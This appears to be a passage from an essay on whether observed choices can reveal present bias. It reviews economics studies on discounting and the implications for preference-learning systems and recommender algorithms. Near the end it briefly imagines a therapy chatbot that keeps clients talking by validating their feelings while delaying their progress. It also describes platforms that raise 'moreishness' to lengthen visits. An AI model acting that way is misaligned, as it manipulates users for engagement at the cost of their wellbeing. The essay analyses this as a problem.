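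The observer could also ask the person to choose well in advance. Skalse and Abate prove that a hyperbolic discounter who looks far enough ahead prefers whichever plan is better without discounting. Under B, a person who must commit n steps before the boat leaves values the trip at 3/(1 + n) − 4/(2 + n). This is positive one step ahead, 0 two steps ahead and negative from then on, so they would decline to book three or more steps ahead. Under A they would book at any distance. Theorem 9 still guarantees rival reward functions in these circumstances, but those functions would have to assign some value to the wait itself, such as the pleasure of looking forward to the trip. For a beta-delta discounter, choosing in advance removes β but not δ, so it can't reveal what they would choose without any discounting.

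The simplest remedy may be to ask the person how they felt on the boat and on the island. The theorems don't rule this out, because they cover only what choices reveal. The question is also easier to answer than what they would choose without impatience, since they only have to report two experiences. But Mindermann and Armstrong count the answer as more behaviour, and interpreting it requires assumptions about honesty and memory. Relying on these assumptions is usually safer than guessing x from a record of boat trips.

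The theorems also don't cover open-ended situations. The hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, so a reward that repeated forever would have no finite value. Skalse and Abate therefore assume that every sequence of choices ends within a fixed number of steps. This isn't a serious limitation in itself, since lives end, but it also means that nobody can return to the same state. A model of the smoker would have to treat each evening as a new state, where a cigarette could have a different value. Assuming that a cigarette is worth the same every evening rules out some of the rivals, but the theorems don't show how many.

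People may also still be learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* covers someone whose choices improve with experience, such as a viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who knows only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero can identify the best option by naming whatever the viewer chose last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much the viewer values each genre. The observer can recover these values if the viewer's errors follow the e^(αQ) rule and the observer knows α and the total of the rewards, because the viewer then makes large mistakes less often than small ones. The paper leaves out discounting, but the result matters for impatience because a system that corrects for it needs to know how much the island should count, and can't work that out just from knowing that somebody prefers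 to take the boat.

Apart from asking the person directly, these remedies mostly depend on knowing how the person discounts. If the observer in the boat example had the wrong value for k, they would also misjudge what a longer crossing or an early booking revealed.

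## Whether choice data can show that a person is time-inconsistent

In the boat example, the observer knew that the traveller discounted hyperbolically with k = 1. A real observer has to infer the discounting from choices too, and first has to establish that the person is time-inconsistent. Procrastination and broken plans don't establish this on their own, because time-consistent people also put things off when they are busy and change their plans when they learn something new.

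### Leaving a task until the deadline

Many people pay a parking fine on the last possible day. Present bias would explain this, and some economists have treated last-minute completion as a sign of it. But the nuisance of paying varies from day to day, so a busy person may wait for the chance of a quieter day. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting.

Suppose someone who doesn't discount at all has nine days to do a task. Finishing is worth 5 to them, minus 1 for the effort on a quiet day or 4 on a busy one. If each day has a one in ten chance of being quiet, they will never work on a busy day before the deadline, since the worst that can come of waiting is another busy day. There is a 43 per cent chance (0.9^8) that they are still waiting on the ninth day, when they will do the work even if the day is busy. In Steinhardt and Evans's example, Alice also worked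 on the last of nine days, but waiting for a quiet day couldn't explain her delay because the observer knew that the work was equally hard for her every day.

In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) prove that the problem is general. In their model, the payoff from doing a task is drawn at random each day from the same distribution. The person sees today's payoff but not later ones, and discounts with some β and δ. If the task is still undone, the probability that they do it today never falls as the deadline approaches, because fewer chances of a good day remain. This is true of both patient and present-biased people.

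They also prove the converse. If these daily chances never fall in a record, then for almost any β and δ, some distribution of payoffs would lead a person with that β and δ to produce exactly that record, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive.

In one example, everyone must file a form today or tomorrow, and half file it today. If δ is 1, a person files today when the effort of filing today is less than β times the average effort of filing tomorrow.

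| β | Possible costs, equally likely | Files today if the cost is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 or 6 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 2 or 6 | 2.8 |
| 0.3 | 1 or 7 | 1.2 |

In every row, the person files today when the cost is low, which is half the time. An observer who can't see the costs could attribute the record to perfect patience or to severe present bias.

To estimate β anyway, researchers usually assume a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack calculate the estimates an analyst would get from unlimited data on a time-consistent person who has five days to do a task. The payoffs follow a uniform distribution. The analyst knows their mean and standard deviation, and that δ is 1, but assumes one of four other standard shapes. The estimates of β range from 0.56 to 0.82, although the true value is 1. Assuming a logistic distribution gives about 0.76, which matters for preference inference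 because the e^(αV) rule implies logistic noise whenever a person chooses between two options. The logistic model also fits the data closely, so the analyst would have little reason to suspect it.

Offering people an earlier deadline would not help either. In this model, even a sophisticated present-biased person never wants one, because it leaves fewer chances of a good day to do the task.

The observer would learn more from knowing what the person would pay each day to keep the option of doing the task later. This amount should drop faster as the days run out if the person is waiting for a good day than if they are present-biased. But the observer needs a lot of such data. In the five-day example, an observer who knows that δ is 1 and that the person is sophisticated can only place β between 0.82 and 1.28. With twenty days of data, an observer who knows δ can estimate β closely, but one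 who doesn't know δ still can't rule out a β of 0.84.

Heidhues and Strack stress that present bias may still be a major reason people finish things at the last minute. Completion times alone can't show how often it is the reason. A system that infers bias from late finishes is relying on its assumptions about how costs vary.

### Changing a planned choice

Time-consistent people can depart from their plans, although doing so seems to be stronger evidence of inconsistency than acting late. In Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment, averaging over all the conditions, about 50 per cent of people chose a healthy snack a week ahead and only 20 per cent did on the day. *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) shows that time-consistent people could have produced these figures.

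Suppose that on the day each person has an 80 per cent chance of preferring the unhealthy snack by 1 unit, and a 20 per cent chance of feeling so full that they prefer the healthy one by 5. Someone ordering in advance who doesn't know how they will feel expects the healthy snack to be better by 0.2 units (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1), so they order it. If 38 per cent of people don't know and 62 per cent do, about 50 per cent order the healthy snack in advance (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.2). On the day, everybody knows how they feel, and 20 per cent choose the healthy snack. About 30 per cent of people have switched to the unhealthy snack, and nobody has switched to the healthy one.

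Strack and Taubinsky prove that an explanation of this kind, in which the person is time-consistent, is nearly always available, even if it is hard to believe that most people know a week ahead how full they will be. Their main theorem covers any choice between two options. It also covers choices along a scale, such as how much work to do today, as long as people like an option less the further it is from their favourite. If the observer knows the person's full ranking in advance, the only pattern that rules out a consistent person is preferring A to B in advance and then preferring B to A on every later occasion. Strack and Taubinsky know of no experiment of this kind in which the reversals were that complete.

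A single exception is enough because choices don't reveal how strongly people feel. Suppose someone orders the healthy snack but prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit on 99 days out of 100. The order still makes sense if they prefer the healthy snack by more than 99 units on the remaining day. A preference learner could reasonably rule out such a strong preference for an apple, but the 5-unit preference in the snack example would be harder to rule out.

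Estimates of β have the same problem. Strack and Taubinsky imagine a person who must split a tedious job between today and a later date. The person plans in advance to do half of it today, but on the day does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. The disutility of doing a share x of the job is x^γ, multiplied by a factor that changes with circumstances such as tiredness. Every estimate in the table fits these data perfectly.

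| Assumption about how costs vary | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's and later costs vary independently and equally | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| The later cost is today's cost times a random factor | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| The expected later cost varies less than today's | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| The expected later cost varies more than today's | 1.53 | 8.17 |

Researchers usually make the assumption in the top row. A β of 0.15 would mean extreme present bias, while a β of 8.17 would mean giving later effort about eight times as much weight as today's.

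The estimates differ so much because an advance plan has to allow for rare days when work is very burdensome. If the burden of working today varies more than the expected burden of working later, a consistent person plans cautiously and can do more than planned on most days. Doing only 45 per cent then points to strong present bias. If the expected later burden varies more, a consistent person would usually do less today than planned, so the same 45 per cent does not indicate present bias and may even suggest the opposite.

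The evidence suggests that tastes and circumstances change enough to matter. If revisions came from a stable trait, the same people should make similar revisions each time. But in a food experiment by Sadoff, Samek and Sprenger, stable differences between people explained only 4 to 11 per cent of the variation in how they revised their choices. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that the figure was at most 2 per cent in a well-known experiment on tedious work. They also find that records of who signed up for commitment contracts aren't enough to determine β.

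Still, most studies find that people revise their plans towards whatever is more immediately gratifying. Changing circumstances could shift plans in either direction, and Strack and Taubinsky doubt that the pattern is a coincidence. It is decent evidence that present bias is common, but it doesn't reliably show that a particular person who ordered fruit and then ate a chocolate bar is present-biased.

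### Estimating β and δ from longer records

Economists often have long records of one kind of decision, such as which brand of margarine a household buys each week. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2020) proves that any β and δ can fit such a record if the utilities are unrestricted, even when the observer knows the exact probability of every choice.

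The usual remedy is to find two situations in which an option is equally good now but has different consequences later. If people choose differently in the two situations, the difference must come from the weight they give to the future. For example, the price of a rival margarine doesn't affect how much a household enjoys the brand it buys today, but it helps predict future prices, which matter to a household that tends to stick with the brand it bought last. Abbring and colleagues prove that two such comparisons normally leave only a limited number of possible pairs of β and δ if the person is sophisticated.

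The remaining pairs of β and δ are hard to tell apart in practice. Abbring and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with a million people making decisions over three periods, with β at 0.8 and δ at 0.5. The estimates of the product βδ were close to the true value of 0.4, but the separate estimates of β and δ were spread widely along the curve of pairs with that product. A choice between now and the next period depends only on βδ, so to separate the two factors, the observer has to detect how today's choice responds to consequences two or more periods away, which is a much weaker effect.

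The most popular correction for impatience sets β to 1 and keeps δ, so it needs separate estimates of the two. If their product is 0.4, β could be 1 and δ 0.4, and the correction would change nothing. But β could also be 0.5 and δ 0.8, and the correction would then double the weight on everything in the future.

Even a precise estimate of a discount factor may not measure how much people discount the future. An earlier analysis of the margarine data assumed exponential discounting and found a δ of 0.41 a week. Taken literally, this estimate means that the households gave anything four weeks away less than 3 per cent of the weight they gave the present. It seems more likely that they didn't think about next month's margarine prices.

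Tsubota (2022), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives a more positive result for a series of decisions with a known end. As the end approaches, less future remains to care about, and the way choices change can determine unique values of β and δ. This requires the person to be sophisticated, to know how their actions affect what happens next, and to have utilities that stay the same throughout. The observer must also know the distribution of the random influences on choice and be able to name enough pairs of equally good options. With five possible situations, the observer needs at least 14 periods of data.

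Tsubota tested the method on simulated people whose true β was 0.85. With 10,000 people and 16 periods, the average estimate was 0.83, but the standard error was 0.197, so one data set of this size would usually fail to rule out a β of 1. The utility estimates were far more precise, with standard errors of about 0.01 or less. However, Tsubota fixed one option's utility at zero in every situation, and an assumption like this can be wrong without the data showing it. Assuming a distribution for the random influences is also a concern, because the assumed distribution determined the estimate of β in Heidhues and Strack's five-day example. An assistant with one user can't use data from 10,000 people to estimate that user's β unless it assumes that they all discount as the user does.

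### When the observer knows the rewards

Unlike Skalse and Abate, Schultheis and colleagues assume that the observer knows the rewards and must infer the discount function. When a person switches from one action to another, the two actions must be equally valuable to them at that moment, so Schultheis and colleagues look for the discount function that makes their values equal at all the observed switches.

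Schultheis and colleagues tried this on two simulated tasks. In one, a person with a steady income can spend it for an immediate reward or invest it for later interest. The simulated person spends at first and later switches to investing. The method's error was lowest close to the true parameters of the hyperbolic function, even after they added noise to the switch times. They had not yet tried the method on real people.

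This simulated person has a hyperbolic discount function and changes course, but they are not time-inconsistent. As in Sozou's model, their discounting represents doubt that fades as time passes safely, so they could have written down the whole schedule at the start and followed it. An observer who recovers a hyperbolic curve therefore can't conclude that someone breaks their plans without also knowing what those plans were.

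### A yardstick that keeps its value

Strack and Taubinsky also describe data that would show whether a person is time-inconsistent. The observer has to measure how strongly the person prefers one option to another, in units whose value to that person doesn't change between the advance choice and the later one.

Money can serve as the unit if the person pays it on some later date. Suppose that, a week ahead, someone would pay $1 to get a healthy snack instead of an unhealthy one. On the day, there is an 80 per cent chance that they would pay $1 to get the unhealthy snack instead, and a 20 per cent chance that they would pay $5 to get the healthy one. A consistent person's advance offer should equal the average of their offers on the day, weighted by probability. Here that average is only 20 cents for the healthy snack, so the person either is inconsistent or finds it unpleasant to resist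 a snack within reach, as in economists' models of temptation.

These offers don't reveal β, because part of the benefit of a healthy snack comes later. A β of 0.5 would explain the 80-cent drop if the unhealthy snack's better taste is worth 80 cents on average, but so would a β of 0.8 if the better taste is worth $3.20.

Work gives a cleaner measure, since all of its unpleasantness falls on the day it is done. Augenblick and Rabin used it in an experiment that asked people how much work they would do for various payments. Suppose a person asks for $8 to do a task when they decide in advance, and for an average of $10 when they decide on the day, with the payment arriving on the same later date in both cases. Their β is then 8/10. The observer doesn't need to know δ, because the gap between the work and the payment is the same both times.

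Asking people for their price at several times before the work would also help to tell present bias from hyperbolic discounting. If the payment comes 30 days after the work, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per day who decides a day ahead asks for 52 per cent of what they would ask on the day of the work. If they decide a week ahead, they ask for 15 per cent. A beta-delta discounter asks for the same percentage whether they decide a day or a week ahead.

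All of this depends on how value is measured. The payments must be small enough that each extra dollar is worth about the same, and a dollar's value must not depend on how hungry or tired the person is. The payment date should also be distant enough that nothing the person learns between the two decisions changes what the money will be worth to them. A study could use work due in a year instead of money.

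Choices about money are a poor measure of impatience when a person's finances are changing. Molnar, Rondinelli and Wong (2026), in *Identifying Time Preference Shocks*, cite evidence that people with fewer resources appear more impatient in choices about money, though not in choices about effort. They therefore compare what people say with what they spend. Someone who has become poorer may say they want money sooner but won't spend more, whereas someone who has become more impatient will do both if they have savings to draw on. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, households that had felt the shaking but suffered no damage gave more impatient answers. Those with enough savings also spent 11 per cent more on everyday goods than comparable households elsewhere. This suggests that the households did become more impatient, but it doesn't show whether they were time-inconsistent. Molnar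 and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs and preferences are hard to separate, but they calculate that fear of an early death could explain the answers only if 40-year-olds came to expect half as many remaining years of life.

A record of cigarette purchases contains no advance choices and no prices for waiting, so a preference learner would have to ask the smoker ahead of time what later payment they would accept to go without a cigarette on a given evening. It would then have to ask again that evening, with a real chance that either answer would be carried out, and repeat this on many evenings. If the standard deviation of the smoker's price on the evening is half its average, 25 evenings would still leave a standard error of 10 per cent in that average. This is precise enough to detect a β of 0.6, but not to distinguish 0.9 from 1.

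## Whether measured impatience is a preference or a miscalculation

We could estimate the smoker's β precisely and still not know its cause. The smoker might ask a high price on the evening because the cigarette is near, or because they are bad at working out what a later payment is worth to them. Experiments with money can separate these causes, because some questions about money have a correct answer.

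### Money that shrinks

*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) compares how people value delayed payments and immediate payments that require similar arithmetic. The researchers gave 500 people 18 questions of each kind, in random order. In the delay questions, people chose between a later payment, such as $42 in 12 months, and a range of smaller sums sooner. In the others, the researchers would pay at once, but would first "shrink" the payment by 4 per cent a stated number of times. A payment of $42 shrunk 12 times is $42 × 0.96^12, or $25.73, so anyone who takes $20 instead gives up $5.73. People had a chance of receiving real money from the shrinking questions, while the delay questions were hypothetical, which allowed waits of up to seven years.

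People made the same pattern of choices in both tasks. They undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, so they seemed very impatient about the first few steps and much less so about later ones. Their impatience declined 86 per cent as steeply in the shrinking task as it did with real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta function to the shrinking task, they got a δ of 0.96, which is exactly right, and a β of 0.85, which economists would normally call present bias even though the task involved no delays.

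Enke and Graeber (2022), in *Noisy Cognition and Intertemporal Choice*, describe how such a curve can arise. People who are unsure of the right answer drift towards a middling one:

answer = λ × correct value + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ is 1 for someone who makes no errors and lower for someone less sure. The default is estimated at about half of the later payment. Suppose a person's true discount rate is 4 per cent a month, the later payment is $50, λ is 0.8 and the default is $25.

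| Months of delay, or times shrunk | Correct value | Answer | Yearly discount implied by the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $48.00 | $43.40 | 82% |
| 12 | $30.64 | $29.51 | 41% |
| 84 | $1.62 | $6.30 | 26% |

The correct values imply a discount of 39 per cent a year in every row, but the answers make the same person look very impatient about next month and fairly patient about a payment seven years away.

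People who put a low value on shrunken sums tended to do the same with delayed ones. After Enke and colleagues controlled for differences between the questions, the correlation was 0.34, about as strong as the one they cite for the same people answering identical delay questions several months apart. That accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation, so people may still differ considerably in how patient they really are.

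### Doubt and harder sums

In another experiment, 645 people answered 12 questions about delayed money. After each answer, they said how certain they were that it matched what the later payment was worth to them. They expressed some doubt about 75 per cent of their decisions. When a question came up twice, they gave a different answer 60 per cent of the time.

Discounting was much more hyperbolic when people doubted their decisions. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, the implied yearly discount fell by a factor of 4.5 in decisions with some doubt and by a factor of 2 in decisions with none. In decisions that were consistent and free of doubt, impatience declined only a tenth as steeply as in the rest. Enke and colleagues conclude that errors cause at least 90 per cent of the decline. They found a similar link between doubt and hyperbolic discounting among 500 people who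 chose between real food-delivery vouchers, each valid for one week.

People who find these questions easy may also differ from the others in patience, so the 90 per cent could be too high. To test whether difficulty itself matters, Enke and colleagues made the questions harder for 302 people by writing either the amounts or the dates as sums. One year became "(6*2/3-3) years", plus some months and days that cancelled out, and people had 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22 to 35 per cent and choices became more hyperbolic. The time limit could have contributed, since the comparison group had none, but Enke and Graeber had run a version in which both groups had 25 seconds. Each extra year of delay lowered people's valuations by 5 per cent of the later payment with plain dates but by only 2 per cent with dates written as sums, although a settled taste for sooner money shouldn't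 depend on how the date is written.

Answers about delay that people are unsure of may not all be mistakes. The shrinking task has a correct answer, but asking people how sure they are of what $50 next year is worth to them assumes that it has a definite value to them. Critics of preference purification would expect many people to have no such figure in mind. Enke and colleagues allow for something similar, since the difficulty of combining amounts and dates may leave people unable to rank two payments precisely.

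One method of measuring present bias avoids the problem. The researcher offers a choice between a payment today and one in six months, then a choice between a payment in six months and one in twelve. Both choices involve a six-month gap, so they are about equally difficult, and any extra impatience in the first must come from something else. Enke and colleagues found extra impatience of about 3 to 4 percentage points a year. It was no larger among people with more doubts, harder questions did not increase it, and in the shrinking task the effect was reversed. They conclude that designs that move both payments into the future are free of this kind of error. The present bias these designs reveal is also much smaller than the fitted β of 0.77 for real delays would suggest.

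### A patient person with poor foresight

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, trace impatience to a different difficulty, which is forecasting how good or bad a future experience will be. Their model describes a perfectly patient person. An experience t days away will be worth u to this person, who imagines it and gets an estimate

s = u + noise

The noise is zero on average, but its variance is σ²t, so it grows in proportion to the delay. The person also knows that experiences of this kind are worth μ on average, with variance v. Bayes' rule tells them to weight each source of information by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on their own estimate is therefore

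D(t) = (1/σ²t) / (1/σ²t + 1/v) = 1/(1 + at), where a = σ²/v

The person's forecast is μ + D(t)(s − μ). The noise cancels out on average, so if μ is 0, the average forecast is u/(1 + at). This is the hyperbolic formula with a in place of k, even though the person cares as much about later days as about today.

Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole in the distance. Swerving has a disutility of 2 and hitting this pothole would have a disutility of 4, but the average for potholes is 1, with a variance of 1, and the noise in the driver's estimate at this distance has a variance of 9. The driver therefore gives the estimate a weight of a tenth, forecasts a disutility of 1.3 on average, which is less than that of swerving, and drives into the hole. This choice doesn't show that the driver cared less about the jolt for being a few seconds away.

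The walker beside the donut shop could be like this driver. If a is 1 per step and μ is 0, a patient walker's forecasts average 3.67 for the donut and 2.90 for the cafe, the same as the naive discounter's values. But the patient walker should go on to the cafe if given a reliable description of how each lunch would feel afterwards, whereas the naive discounter already knows this and goes into the shop anyway. Practice should also help the patient walker. Gabaix and Laibson predict less apparent discounting in people who know a kind of choice well, so their model is a poor explanation for impatience in somebody who has eaten both lunches every week for years.

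The model can also make a mildly pleasant event look better from further away, which ordinary discounting can't do. This happens when μ is above 0, because forecasts drift towards μ as the delay grows. With μ at 1 and a at 0.1, an event worth 0.5 seems worth 0.75 when it is ten days off.

These patient people can change their minds just as the hyperbolic discounter did about the $100 and the $110, because they know exactly what the smaller reward is worth once it is available but still have to forecast the value of the larger one. They have no reason to prevent this change, because they expect to know more on the day than they do now. They would therefore never pay for a locked savings account, though a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter might. Gabaix and Laibson point out that markets offer few products whose only purpose is commitment, and that people in experiments will pay little or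 nothing for it. The Philippine savers who locked up their money for no extra interest are harder to explain with this model, unless they misunderstood the offer or wanted to keep the money from relatives.

Some of the best evidence for the model comes from monkeys. Gabaix and Laibson describe a study by Blanchard and Hayden in which monkeys seemed to discount rewards by 10 per cent a second when they faced an abstract choice on a screen, but hardly discounted them when they faced the same timings in a foraging task. In another study, people who had to wait an hour before deciding how to divide up some work chose more patiently.

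The evidence about dated payments fits the model less well. Enke and Graeber say the model predicts a link between doubt and the extra impatience people show when one option is immediate, but they found no such link. They also report that doubtful people discount more over two successive half-years than over the whole year at once, which the model does not predict. The shrinking task, moreover, involves no future experience to forecast. Poor foresight more plausibly explains the choice of the smoker, who has to imagine being breathless at 60, than the choice of someone comparing $40 with $50.

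### Impatience that better arithmetic would not remove

In *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015), people divided tedious work between two dates, deciding once in advance and again when the first date arrived. A companion study had people divide money. The estimates of β mentioned at the start, 0.89 for effort and 0.97 for money, come from this research. Changes in how tired or busy people were could explain some of the revised plans. But *Working over Time* also found that people who showed more present bias about work were more likely to want a binding commitment, which noisy forecasts alone would not produce.

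Experiments may even understate how strongly people want to put off immediate effort. Researchers often ask many questions and carry out only one of the answers, picked at random, so no single choice has a certain consequence. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the consequence was certain as well as immediate.

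Money can tempt people in this way too, if it arrives soon enough. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela (2020) studied 494 adults from two poor settlements in Nairobi. Each person decided 48 times how to divide 400 or 600 shillings between an earlier and a later date. Each shilling they moved to the later date grew to between 1.1 and 4 shillings. The median participant spent 146 shillings a day, so the sums were substantial. All the payments went through the same mobile-money service, and 98 per cent of participants expected them to arrive on time.

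In some sessions, same-day payments arrived as people were finishing the experiment. In others, they arrived by six in the evening, at least four hours later.

| | Paid immediately | Paid by evening |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken early when the early date is today | 47.7% | 43.6% |
| Share taken early when both dates are weeks away | 44.9% | 42.9% |
| Estimated β | 0.90 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

A few hours' wait removed nearly all of the present bias. Arithmetic errors are unlikely to explain this, because the interest rates and the gaps between dates were the same in both kinds of session. Enke and colleagues also consider this kind of comparison, between today and later dates, free of such errors. Gabaix and Laibson's formula fits poorly too, since noise that grows steadily with delay would not have such a large effect in an afternoon when the same people discounted a whole week by only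 5 or 6 per cent.

People with at least 1,000 shillings in the bank were about as present-biased as the rest, which counts against another possible explanation, a shortage of cash. The effect is modest, at 2.8 percentage points of the budget, and individuals varied widely. Among those paid immediately, 61 per cent had an estimated β below 1, compared with 55 per cent of those paid in the evening.

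These results help to explain why money experiments disagree. According to Enke and colleagues, a 2021 meta-analysis by Imai, Rutter and Camerer shows that experiments in which people divide a sum between two dates often find a β of about 1. Balakrishnan and colleagues counted eight such studies, including their own. In five, the earliest payment was or may have been slightly delayed, and only one of those found present bias, among people who were about to be paid their wages. Of the three that paid immediately, two found substantial present bias. An average over all such studies would therefore depend partly on how quickly the researchers paid.

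### Two ways to discredit impatience

Pointing out a miscalculation is a different criticism from the evolutionary debunking argument. Joel, who kept his impatience after hearing about the crows, spent his bonus on a weekend away instead of his pension. Suppose the bonus was $1,000 and the pension would have earned 5 per cent a year for 40 years. Joel added 40 payments of $50 to the $1,000 and thought he was giving up $3,000, but with compound interest he was giving up about $7,040. His choice doesn't show that he prefers $1,000 now to $7,040 later, because he never considered that trade. A system designed to respect his preferences has no such preference to respect, and should show him the right figure.

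If Joel sees the figure and still chooses the weekend, he does prefer it. The evolutionary argument applies only in that case. According to that argument, Joel's preference is real but shouldn't count for much, given why people have such wants.

A defender of impatience can accept the first criticism and reject the second. On Hume's view, Joel's first choice is open to correction because it depended on a false belief, but his second is not, because he now knows the right figure. This also partly answers the complaint that economists who remove k from a person's choices can't say what error they are correcting. In the shrinking task they can identify the error, because the person ends up with less money than they could have had at the same moment.

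The two criticisms also call for different corrections. The person in the table of $50 payments, who truly discounts by 4 per cent a month, answered $43.40 for a payment a month away and $6.30 for one seven years away. Correcting the miscalculation raises the first to $48 but lowers the second to $1.62, so it makes the person less patient about the distant future. Enke and colleagues observed the same crossover. People with doubts acted less patiently than confident people over short delays and more patiently over long ones. Someone who rejects near-bias would say both payments should count as $50, if the 4 per cent is near-bias and the dollars stand for enjoyment.

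Enke and colleagues infer that policy should try to reduce hyperbolic choices about money because they are errors, rather than accommodate them as preferences. Their evidence supports this for the shape of the discount curve, but not for the steady discounting that remains when people calculate well, or for the tendency to choose immediate cash in Nairobi. People who disagree about near-bias can agree to correct miscalculations, but they will still disagree about the impatience that remains.

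The shrinking task also weakens one piece of evidence for the evolutionary story. If people produce a hyperbolic curve even when there is nothing to wait for, the same curve in their choices about delayed money is poor evidence that they inherited a response to uncertain food. The monkeys' patience while foraging raises a similar doubt about hyperbolic discounting in animals. The evolutionary story could still explain why immediate rewards are especially attractive, or why people steadily prefer sooner rewards to later ones.

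### Who takes advice to wait

People have little reason to let an economist choose for them if they like having things sooner, but they might welcome help if they suspect they are making a mistake. Enke and Graeber tested this with 153 people who chose between food vouchers available today and larger ones available between a week and two months later. After participants had chosen and said how sure they were, the researchers told them that several academic economists recommended the later voucher every time. The researchers also said that the right choice depended on each person's own preferences, and that they were neither encouraging nor discouraging a change.

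Thirty-four per cent of the participants revised their choices, almost always towards waiting. After allowing for how impatient their first answers were, those who had expressed any doubt were 16 percentage points (80 per cent) more likely to revise than those who had expressed none.

This suggests that an assistant could ask users how confident they are, offer its calculations to those who are unsure about taking the smaller voucher, and leave confident users alone. But confidence is an imperfect guide, because people like Joel can be sure of a wrong figure. Unsure people may also be more willing to follow any expert, or more eager to please the researchers. The economists only recommended patience, so the experiment can't show whether unsure people wanted to be more patient or just wanted someone else to decide. Advising some participants to take the earlier voucher would help distinguish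 between these explanations.

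## What happens when systems learn from impulsive choices

The economists who recommended the later voucher gave their advice once, but a video app learns from every choice its users make and selects what to show them next accordingly. If it wrongly treats an impulse as a preference, it will show them more of whatever triggered the impulse, and then learn from the choices they make in response.

### A bowl of chips

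In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who has absent-mindedly eaten nearly all the potato chips. A host who infers what the guest wants from this behaviour refills the bowl, though the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach.

Their model puts an online platform in the host's position. The people running it want to make users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has a deliberate system and an impulsive one. While the user is interested, each item is worth v to the deliberate system, and viewing it uses up time worth W elsewhere. After each item there is a probability q that the interest continues. Once it has gone, further items are worth nothing, but each item has a probability p of being so tempting that the user goes on to the next without considering whether to leave.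 Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness". For an average visit,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With v at 3 and W at 1, the results are:

| Interest (q) | Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Raising p from 0 to 0.75 lengthens the visit from 2 items to 5 but cuts its value from 4 to 1. More interesting content, in the last row, also produces visits of 5 items, but these are worth 10. Visit length alone therefore doesn't show which change the platform has made. If the platform keeps raising p because visits keep getting longer, their value falls to zero at p = 0.8. Above that, the user stops visiting, like the sophisticated person who never joins the gym.

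Other data can help show whether content is moreish. In the model, a reminder to take a break has little effect on people who are still interested, but it gives people who are merely hooked a chance to leave. If many users leave at the reminder, the content is probably moreish. Longer visits by fewer people are another warning sign.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate system's preferences as the person's "actual" ones, so an item that keeps someone on the platform only by impulse adds no value, even if they enjoy it. If that enjoyment counted, at 1.5 units per item, the visit with p at 0.75 would be worth 5.5, and the platform would have been right to lengthen it. Whether it should count is the same question as in the dispute about the donut.

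### Training an algorithm by refusing

Users can try to teach an algorithm what they want by ignoring what merely tempts them, and *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) reports behavioural evidence that they do. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead a user must look for this to be worthwhile.

In Shirali's model, the deliberate system decides whether to open an item and the impulsive system determines how long the user stays. The algorithm maximises viewing time. Suppose a tempting video is worth 8 to the user and a useful one is worth 10, but the tempting one holds their attention twice as long. So many other people prefer the tempting kind that the algorithm shows it by default. By refusing one, the user reveals that they are different and gets useful videos from then on. They lose 8 now and gain 2 at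 every later step. If they discount each step by γ, refusing is better when

10γ/(1 − γ) > 8/(1 − γ)

This requires a γ above 0.8. Shirali defines the user's planning horizon as 1/(1 − γ), so the user must look more than 5 steps ahead. With values of 10 and 9.5, the horizon must exceed 20 steps. A user with a shorter horizon accepts every tempting video, and the algorithm keeps supplying them.

A button for expressing disinterest makes this easier, even though clicking it takes a little effort and brings no direct benefit. If the effort is tiny, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 steps to 3. The algorithm can learn from the click what kind of user this is, so the user no longer has to refuse every tempting video to show it. They can open tempting videos just under half the time, and useful videos will still bring the algorithm more viewing time. The user then gives up about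 4 units instead of 8 to show their type.

Shirali's deliberate system discounts at a constant rate. If it were present-biased, the button would matter even more. For a naive user with β at 0.7 and δ close to 1, refusing this video instead of the next one means giving up 8 now for an extra 10 at the next step, which feels like 7. The user therefore always plans to refuse the next one and never does. Clicking the button means giving up about 4 now for an extra 6, which feels like 4.2, so the user clicks straight away.

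The model also applies to chatbots. Shirali imagines a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings while delaying their progress. To teach it otherwise, a client would have to realize that the comfort wasn't helping and break off the conversation. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of item is worth to them, which may not be true of therapy clients.

### Donuts, kale and the deliberate system

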